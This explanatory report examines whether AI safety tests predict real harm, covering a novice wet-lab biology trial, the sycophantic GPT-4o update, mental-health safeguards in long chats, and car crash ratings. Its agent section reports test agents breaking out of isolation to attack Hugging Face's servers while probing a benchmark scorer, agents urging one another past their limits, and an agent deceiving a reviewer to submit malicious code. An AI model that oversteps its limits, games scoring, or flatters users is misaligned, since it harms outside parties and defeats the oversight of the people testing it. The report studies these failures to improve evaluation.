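An experiment can add to the evidence from correlations by changing a model and checking whether its score changes. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for buyers without a suitable benchmark, such as a Norwegian public agency choosing a chatbot. It compared ordinary models with copies of the same size that had been altered to remove their tendency to refuse. One language model played the user in eight Norwegian scenarios and another judged the conversations. In the more reliable setups, a randomly chosen run of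 an ordinary model outscored a run of an altered copy at least 89 percent of the time. The model under test also explained more of the variation in scores than the model playing the user or the judge did, and after ten runs the average was stable to within about one point out of 100.

This result comes closer to Borsboom and colleagues' causal condition than any of the correlations do, because the researchers altered the attribute, in this case refusal, and the score changed. But Gautam and colleagues say the result does not show that the score reflects real-world safety. To learn whether a higher score would mean fewer people harmed, an agency needs to observe what people do with the answers, in a trial or after release.

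## Biology tests compared with a laboratory trial

Biological misuse is one feared harm for which researchers have observed what people do with a model's answers. AI developers worry that a chatbot could help someone with little training make a dangerous virus. Nobody can ethically test that directly, but in 2025 a research team gave novices access to leading models in a working laboratory and counted how many completed related but safe tasks. By then, the models were outscoring virologists on written tests.

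### Missing knowledge or missing skill

Successful biological attacks are very rare. Few people want to commit one, and experts disagree about what holds back those who do.

The knowledge view is that would-be attackers fail because they don't know what to do. Much of the information is public, but a beginner has to find it, understand it and put it together. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Jasper Götting, a researcher at the nonprofit SecureBio, who sees a "stark qualitative difference" between typing a question and getting a synthesised answer, and having to search for the pieces. If lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, a model that answers expert questions removes it.

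On the skill view, the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people cannot easily put into writing. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentorship and that delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and the senses. On this view, a novice with perfect written instructions would still fail often.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about why an experiment has gone wrong and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on the portions they answered, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, says that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on questions in their own specialities.

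Troubleshooting is closer to practical skill than textbook facts are. But a written question already contains an expert's account of the problem, while a novice has to notice that something is wrong and describe it. Someone who treats a high score as a sign of danger therefore relies on a chain of inferences, which Kane's method makes explicit:

1. The model answers expert questions correctly.
2. A novice who uses the model gets answers that are just as good.
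3. The novice can carry out the advice in a laboratory.
4. When more novices can do the laboratory work, an attack becomes more likely.

The test provides direct evidence only for the first step. The remaining steps are plausible if the knowledge view is right, but the third fails if the skill view is right. Some developers acknowledge this limit. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which ranks a new model among the best on the test's text-only questions, says that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk and not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a newer written test of experimental planning, also does not measure whether a model's plans improve results in a laboratory.

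### Novices on written tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

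Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28 percent, about half the score of the latest models alone. Some of that gap may exist because the models tested alone were newer, but the novices probably also failed to get the best answers from the models they had. They still scored above the experts' average. If the test measured the ability to do virology, this result would mean that a few hours with a chatbot made beginners better at it than leading virologists.

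### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had novices do the laboratory work by hand. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer.

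From June to August 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that cannot replicate on its own. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

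Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before the trial. Four of the people with models (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of those who had only the internet (6.6 percent). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the rates for the individual tasks.

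| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference in growing cells was significant (80 against 63 percent, P = 0.025), but that was one of several comparisons. The group with models also got further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of that group completed the step.

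### Neither a benefit nor proof of no benefit

Slightly fewer people with models completed the core tasks than people without them, but so few in either group finished that the trial cannot rule out a benefit. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have had the higher rate.

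Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8 percent with the internet and 40.4 percent with models. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If models had raised completion from 6.6 to about 12 percent, a trial of this size would have missed the effect almost two times in three.

The researchers later combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that a novice with AI models was 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task as a novice with the internet alone, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 novices could complete a task with the internet alone, about 28 would do so with AI models, though the plausible range is 15 to 52. The analysis gives an 85.5 percent probability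 that AI models helped at all.

The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison with the same result. It still makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely for typical novices. This surprised many specialists. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27 percent with models and 12 percent without.

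The trial partly checked the written tests' criterion validity, much as the arrhythmia trial had checked a proxy against deaths. But participants could switch freely between models, so Hong and colleagues could not compare the help from high-scoring and low-scoring models. Researchers would have to assign models with different scores to different groups to learn whether a higher test score means more help in the laboratory. METR says that adding another model to such a trial is straightforward once the participants are there.

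### Do the written tests overstate the danger?

The simplest explanation for the modest result is that written tests leave out most of what makes laboratory work hard. Zhang estimated a fourfold gain on written tasks, well above the trial's 1.42, although the studies differed in participants, models and measures of success. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) also finds that models do comparatively badly on written laboratory problems that require tacit knowledge.

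The trial was also easier in some ways than real misuse would be for a novice working alone and in secret. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the organisers had simplified some of the tasks and separated them from one another.

But the results do not fully fit the skill view either. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and a trained eye. Of the core tasks, it was also the one where the models' advantage looked clearest. Assembling DNA involved more planning on a computer, which a language model might be expected to do well, but the models often gave wrong answers there.

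Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined those mistakes in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The original coding suggested that 56 participants with access to models had planned the DNA task correctly but only 12 of them had completed it, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. From laboratory notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been 41 percent rather than 21 percent.

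That estimate may be too high for novices in general, because the people who planned well may also have had better manual skills. SecureBio also has a stake in the question because it developed the Virology Capabilities Test. Still, the notebooks are good evidence that bad advice held people back, as well as poor manual skills. In that respect, the written tests overstated even the knowledge novices could get from the models.

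### Larger trials, experienced users and newer models

If wrong advice was a major cause of failure, the result could change quickly as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and that they handle poorly written questions much better than the older models did. But better advice may not lead to more completed tasks, and no team appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

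The participants were novices, and people with a few years of training might have gained more from the models. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often cannot recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, as experts can. About 40 percent of the group with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. The trial provides no direct evidence about people with more training, or about teams of experts trying to design something new. METR expects studies of expert teams to be much harder to run.

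The case for the written tests is therefore weaker for mid-2025 models than for current ones. People who concluded from the scores in 2025 that chatbots had turned novices into competent virologists were probably wrong. The trial also does not show that models its participants never used are safe. A larger trial with the same models would narrow the interval around 1.42 but would not show how much current models help novices.

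### Precautions before proof

Until recently, developers could use written tests to rule out a serious risk, because a model that knew less than experts was unlikely to give a novice expert help. METR points out that this argument fails once models outperform experts on most of the tests. But a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because a novice may be unable to use its answers.

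According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. OpenAI took such a precaution in July 2025, while the trial's participants were still in the laboratory, by classifying a model as "High" for biological capability. A company can classify a model on these grounds without having measured the danger.

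Waiting for proof would be risky because safeguards take months to build. In METR's post, one of the trial's authors advises companies to develop them before a trial shows an urgent need and to decide in advance which results would require their use. Early deployment also gives developers time to reduce false alarms, such as refusals of scientists' legitimate questions. These refusals are a real drawback, and the modest effect in the trial is a reason to take them into account.

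How long a company can wait for better evidence depends on whether it can reverse a release. If a later trial finds that a model helps novices too much, the company can tighten the safeguards on its own service, but not on copies that people have already downloaded. The case for testing with people before release is therefore stronger for downloadable models.

Four leading models came out while the trial was running, so running a trial before every release is hardly practical. METR proposes running one about every six months to check the written tests that developers use in between. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, while creating the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million, and METR considers skilled staff a greater constraint than money. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and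 up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Even if a future trial showed a clear benefit, the last inference, from laboratory success to attacks, would still depend on judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

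## Harms observed in deployed AI systems

The laboratory trial measured what novices did with AI models under supervision. After release, millions of people use a model in ways its testers never tried, and the tests don't cover some of the ways this causes harm. Events in 2025 and 2026 led AI developers to revise two assumptions about how harm happens. Chatbot testers had mainly looked for forbidden content in single replies, but some problems developed over whole conversations. Testers of AI agents had mostly assumed that harm starts with a person asking for it. The incidents that led developers to revise this second assumption happened during evaluations rather than in ordinary use, but they affected outside companies and people.

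### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI had changed the model's system prompt by 27 April, and it began to restore the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

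OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had passed the company's checks. It generally scored well on offline evaluations, the test sets that staff run before a release. The safety tests that could block a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", although staff also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the evaluation scores and A/B results. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

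The safety scores may have been accurate. Most of the blocking tests were designed around one kind of harm, in which a malicious user gets dangerous help from the model. A reply that encourages someone's rash decision involves no malicious user and may contain nothing forbidden, so those tests did not cover it.

The A/B test failed for another reason. OpenAI had begun using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test also counted those ratings. A model trained to win approval should score well on such a test whether or not its replies are good for people, so a good result provided little independent evidence that they were. This fits Goodhart's law, but OpenAI's diagnosis is tentative, and the problem may have come from a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial.

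OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' judgement. Its account describes how the model behaved but gives no count of people harmed. OpenAI released and withdrew the update suddenly, so it could have treated the change as a rough natural experiment and compared signs of distress before, during and after. It reports no such comparison, and the few days the update was live may be too short to show harm that builds up slowly.

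### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. The company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later.

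The same statement describes a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes he can drive 24 hours a day. ChatGPT might respond with curiosity and subtly reinforce that belief.

An ordinary test could reveal the hotline failure if testers repeated the dangerous question late in a long conversation. The sleepless driver's case is harder to test for, because no single reply has to break a rule. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of delusion-related language in conversations with chatbots, argues that replies that are harmless individually can add up to a pattern of reinforcement. A judge who marked each reply separately could pass them all. Most safety benchmarks use single exchanges, so they cannot detect either failure.

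Some users and families have gone to court. *DelusionEval* (2026) notes that lawsuits have alleged that GPT-4o intensified delusions and suicidal thinking. According to OpenAI, a court has since brought together a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT in a single California proceeding. This step is procedural and does not establish that the claims are true. In another statement, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The admission concerns the model's replies, and determining whether they made anyone ill or contributed to a death requires evidence about the person as well as the transcript.

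### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often people showed signs of crisis or emotional reliance in a given week.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

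The user figure for suicide counts only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones. At April's figure of 500 million weekly users, 0.07 percent would be 350,000 people and 0.15 percent would be 750,000. The categories overlap, so adding these numbers would count some people twice.

Rare signs are hard to count. Suppose 1,000 of a million users show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds 800 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 1,800 people, more than half of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change materially.

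In the expected-harm formula, these percentages are closest to exposure. They suggest how often someone who may be in crisis talks to ChatGPT, not how often it responds badly or makes the crisis worse. People have psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and some of them would turn to ChatGPT for help.

OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline tests for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how the August version of GPT-5, released before the new tests existed, scored on them. On the older test for suicidal intent, 87 percent of its replies were acceptable, compared with only 27 percent on the new mental health test and 51 percent on the emotional reliance test. Nobody could have found the weaknesses in these two areas from the older scores. OpenAI had built the new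 tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the low scores do not mean that most ordinary replies to distressed users were unacceptable.

An updated GPT-5, released on 3 October, scored 93 percent on the mental health test and 98 percent on emotional reliance. OpenAI also used real conversations and clinicians' ratings to estimate the improvement. The table shows the fall in unsatisfactory replies as measured by each method. The automated column is calculated from the rounded scores in OpenAI's October announcement.

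| Type of conversation | Automated test | Real conversations | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The first two columns compare the October version with August's GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 already handled mental health emergencies better than GPT-4o, so the clinicians should have found the larger improvement, but they found a smaller one. The conversations differed, so the results can't be compared exactly, but this pattern would be expected if the model had partly learned the test. OpenAI uses the same written guides to train its models and to track their performance. On suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI had tested for years, the three methods gave much closer results.

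All three methods point to better replies, and the improvement is probably real. Its size depends on who judges the replies, since the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 percent of them. None of the methods measured how users fared afterward.

### Tests of whole conversations

OpenAI also built a test from long, difficult conversations and estimated that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable on it. The published results cover conversations in which someone asks for instructions for suicide or self-harm. They show whether an existing safeguard keeps working as a conversation gets longer, the weakness OpenAI had described in August, but not whether a model gradually reinforces a delusion.

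Other researchers have tried to measure that by having one language model play the user. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) combined five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six conversational aims to create 30 simulated users, who talked to nine chatbots. Automated judges scored each turn and the whole conversation on a graded risk scale. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), each conversation runs for 16 turns and the simulated user's distress follows a set course, so researchers can study the effects of delusion and distress together. The paper also tested possible remedies, such as having the chatbot summarise the conversation before it replies.

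A simulated user can react to what the chatbot says, but a language model writes those reactions. The 30 profiles in the nine-chatbot study are approximations that nobody has calibrated against real patients. *DelusionEval* uses real transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and researchers compare a model's replies with those the users originally received. These conversations are much closer to the harm, but 18 people who had a bad experience don't represent users in general. The transcripts are also fixed, so a user's later messages stay the same even when a new model's reply might have calmed him down earlier.

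Testing with both kinds of conversation makes sense because their weaknesses differ. OpenAI says it is also developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. The company has tried giving its models summaries of safety-relevant context as well. It reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases, again based on its own measurement of replies.

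### The Hugging Face incident

A refusal test for agents checks whether an agent declines a harmful request. In July 2026, agents caused harm that nobody had requested, which this kind of test does not measure.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says that its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

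*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, reconstructed what the agents did. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

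Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete legitimately, so they looked for other ways to get a passing score. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI first said that the agents were after the solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

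Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway, while others declined. Their instructions allowed them to use only a specified software flaw, and they discussed that restriction at length, so misunderstanding the rules cannot explain all of their conduct.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found similar conduct in its own tests that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and deceived people to win approval for it, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

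Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. This implies that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of 35. These fractions are not reliable estimates of the two models' failure rates, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind.

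AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its limits, but agents also exceeded those limits in runs where they had what they needed to complete it. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real.

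OpenAI had also run its test without the usual safeguards, to find out the most its models could do. It later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. People who use ChatGPT for ordinary work can therefore expect far less of this conduct than occurred in July. The finding is less reassuring about developers' own laboratories, where staff often run new models without those protections.

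### Refusal rates and legitimate tasks

Suppose an agent service receives 1,000 harmful requests and a million legitimate tasks. If its developer raises the refusal rate from 95 to 99 percent, the number of harmful requests that get through falls from 50 to 10. If the agent also exceeds its authority in one legitimate task out of 10,000, that adds 100 harmful events, which the refusal rate does not measure.

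In July, the agents needed to accept the cyber exercises and stop when they could not complete them within the rules. Refusing the exercises would not have been a sensible safeguard in this case either, because OpenAI and AISI had good reasons to ask for them and an agent that declined would have been useless for the purpose.

Refusal training might still help, because an agent that has learned to decline a person's request to break into a company may also decline when another agent suggests it, as some agents did. METR thinks the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions. But a developer would have to measure these effects during legitimate tasks, because AgentHarm scores measure only how far an agent carries out harmful instructions. The scores also rank agents differently from other safety benchmarks.

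Researchers had published more suitable tests before the incident. An early one, MACHIAVELLI, uses text-based games in which an agent can often score higher by behaving unethically. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives agents ordinary work with performance targets and checks whether they break legal, ethical or safety rules to meet them. Nobody in these tests asks for a violation or tries to trick the agent.

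*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) adds a comparison between levels of pressure. It scores a justified refusal as zero and gives higher scores when agents bargain over a rule or argue that an important goal justifies breaking it. In the low-pressure control case, the agent reports that no permitted option exists. If the same agent breaks the rule under higher pressure, researchers have evidence that pressure caused the change. This harm model fits the July incidents well because many of the agents faced tasks that seemed impossible.

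Developers could have learned about the general tendency from these tests, but not about its scale. An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently among hundreds of others that share discoveries and give one another assignments. In July, agents sometimes dropped their objections after another agent told them to go ahead.

OpenAI says it is expanding the graders that reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and AISI has added checks that its tasks have a legitimate solution. AISI is also restricting internet access and introducing live monitoring. These last two measures limit the damage from a failure, so safer evaluations would not by themselves show that the models behave better.

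### Who reports an incident

Most of what outsiders know about the July incidents comes from the organisations that ran the tests. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The earlier period matters because, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

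OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that any removals important to its conclusions are marked. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to models. It says that some of its decisions about wording and redactions were affected by its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators. Because the transcripts were so long, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read them, and METR cannot rule out that the model misled it. The main counts are still credible, because METR traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that sent them and estimated that it had a bit over 90 percent of the relevant activity.

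Researchers studying AI incidents in general rely on public databases, which are mainly collections of news stories. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes five filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the report then has to enter the database. If a sudden, dramatic harm had an 80 percent chance of passing each filter and a slow, diffuse one had a 30 percent chance, about 33 percent of the dramatic cases and 0.24 percent of the slow ones would reach the database. If the two harms were equally common, the database would contain about 135 dramatic cases for each slow one.

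*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that it probably undercounts dependence on chatbots, which develops slowly, as well as subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems. Journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms supplied every account, and none came from a child.

Incident databases are more useful for identifying how AI systems cause harm than for measuring how often they do. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) derived six mechanisms from more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database and checked them against a random sample of 200. Misuse of a system against its developer's intentions, the usual subject of refusal tests, is only one of the six. Another is integration harm, an unintended result of using AI in a particular setting, which can occur without any malfunction. Hoffmann also concludes that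 the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, since many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. The data don't establish this, because simple systems could cause more incidents in total if they are used much more widely, even if each use is safer.

### Missing denominators and uncertain causes

Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company that files with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet. OpenAI also has a huge number of users and heavy press coverage. Without knowing how many conversations each company's products handle, nobody can say whether OpenAI's are more dangerous per conversation than a competitor's.

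Trends in incident and lawsuit counts are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, points out that public attention to AI produces more incident reports even if the harm stays the same, and that journalists may stop reporting failures that have become routine. Lawsuit counts partly reflect how lawyers respond to AI.

AISI's 122 runs are unusual in having a clear denominator. For the Hugging Face incident, METR says only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The 700 attackers would be 3.5 percent of 20,000 agents, but under 1 percent of 80,000. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting denominators from the organisations that deploy AI, including their records of near misses (failures caught before they did damage).

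Even a good denominator would not settle what caused a harm. Suppose researchers found delusions twice as often among heavy chatbot users as among light ones. Heavy use might cause delusions, or people who are becoming ill might use chatbots more. A statistic called the E-value gives the strength that a hidden common cause would need to explain the whole difference. For a risk ratio RR it is

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

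When RR is 2, E is about 3.4. An earlier psychotic illness could account for the result if it made both heavy use and delusions at least 3.4 times as likely. It may well raise the risk of delusions that much, but its effect on chatbot use is unknown. Researchers could learn more by following the same people over time, or by randomly assigning users to different safeguards and comparing their outcomes.

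Better reporting would improve the counts of harms from AI. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing databases contain only what people have published or volunteered, usually in little detail, so investigators often cannot trace an incident's cause. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, recommend learning from industries such as aviation. NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for American aviation that can guarantee anonymity and offers reporters some protection from liability. People are more willing to report their mistakes to NASA because it does not regulate airlines and cannot punish those who report. Regulators also need mandatory reports to hold companies responsible, and Wei and Heim suggest keeping these separate from the voluntary reports used to learn from incidents. By November 2025, only China, the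 European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specifically for general-purpose AI, and the European rules had not yet taken effect.

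## Updating and withdrawing ratings

The Federal Trade Commission took 42 years to withdraw its approval of cigarette tar ratings. Car crash testers have revised their ratings much more often, and researchers have compared several versions with driver deaths.

The federal star rating described at the start uses a test in which the whole front of a car hits a flat barrier. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit funded by American car insurers, runs other tests and rates each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. The last column below gives the Institute's estimates of how much lower a driver's risk of death was in a car rated good than in one rated poor.

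| Test | Since | Procedure | Reduction in risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap | 1995 | 40% of the car's front hits a crushable barrier at 40 mph | 46% in frontal crashes |
| Side | 2003 | A 3,300-pound barrier hits the car's side at 31 mph | 70% in left-side crashes |
| Small overlap | 2012 | 25% of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph | 12% in frontal crashes |

The institute added the small-overlap test after studying people badly hurt in cars with good frontal ratings. In about a quarter of those crashes, only the outer corner of the car had hit something, such as a tree or another car's corner. A car's main crash beams are closer to its center, so they can miss the obstacle, and the front wheel may then push back into the footwell. The earlier test had been accurate, and it had helped to make this kind of crash responsible for a larger share of the remaining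 injuries.

### Crash ratings and driver deaths

Teoh and Lund reported the side-impact result in 2011. They divided the number of drivers killed in left-side crashes from 2000 to 2009 by the estimated number involved in such crashes. They included only vehicles with standard side airbags for the head and torso, so that the comparison would not simply show the benefit of having airbags. They also adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Drivers' risk of death was 49 percent lower in vehicles rated marginal than in those rated poor, 64 percent lower in those rated acceptable and 70 percent lower in those rated good.

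The ratings therefore put the vehicles in the right order, although most of the benefit came from avoiding the worst ones. By these estimates, moving from acceptable to good reduces the risk by about 17 percent. Cautious people may buy well-rated cars and crash less often, but this matters less because the study counted deaths among drivers who had already crashed. Cautious drivers may also have milder crashes, and the adjustments would not fully correct for that.

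Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall (2010) handled that problem differently in a Swedish study. They used two-car collisions to compare models with different ratings from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. The risk of a fatal injury was 68 percent lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, with a margin of error of 32 percentage points. The risk of a fatal or serious injury was 23 percent lower, with a margin of error of 8 points.

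The 12 percent for the small-overlap test is lower, but it covers all frontal crashes, and only some of them resemble the test. Most of the cars in that comparison probably also did well in the older frontal test, and an added test can only reduce the harm that remains after earlier improvements.

### Strengthening the tested side

At first the institute ran the small-overlap test only on the driver's side. In 2016 it ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, protected the passenger well enough for a good rating. In a Toyota RAV4, the structure intruded 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's, and the door opened.

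Some manufacturers had strengthened the driver's side, which earned the good rating, and done less for the passenger's side. The rating was correct for drivers, and the passenger's side had not necessarily become weaker, but a family would reasonably have assumed that both front seats offered similar protection. The institute began to rate the passenger's side in 2017, which gave manufacturers a reason to strengthen both.

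Testers can check a rating without years of injury records by changing a detail of the test that should not affect the result and seeing whether the result changes. A large difference suggests that designers have designed for the test procedure more than for the danger it represents.

### Rear passengers, women and pedestrians

Rear seats fell behind front seats because they missed many of the improvements in airbags and seat belts, not because they became more dangerous. The institute reported in 2022 that, in vehicles from model year 2007 onwards, belted people in the rear had a 46 percent higher risk of fatal injury than belted people in front. The institute added a small dummy behind the driver in its moderate-overlap test and tested 15 small SUVs. Two got a good rating and nine got a poor one.

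Frontal tests have relied heavily on a dummy the size of an average man, although the institute's side test has used dummies the size of a small woman from the beginning. In 2011 Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall found that belted female drivers had 47 percent higher odds of severe injury than belted male drivers in comparable crashes. The institute later attributed much of the difference to the lighter cars women tend to drive and the types of crashes they have, although women still suffered more leg injuries. A smaller dummy would help address differences between women's and men's bodies, but not differences in the weight of their cars.

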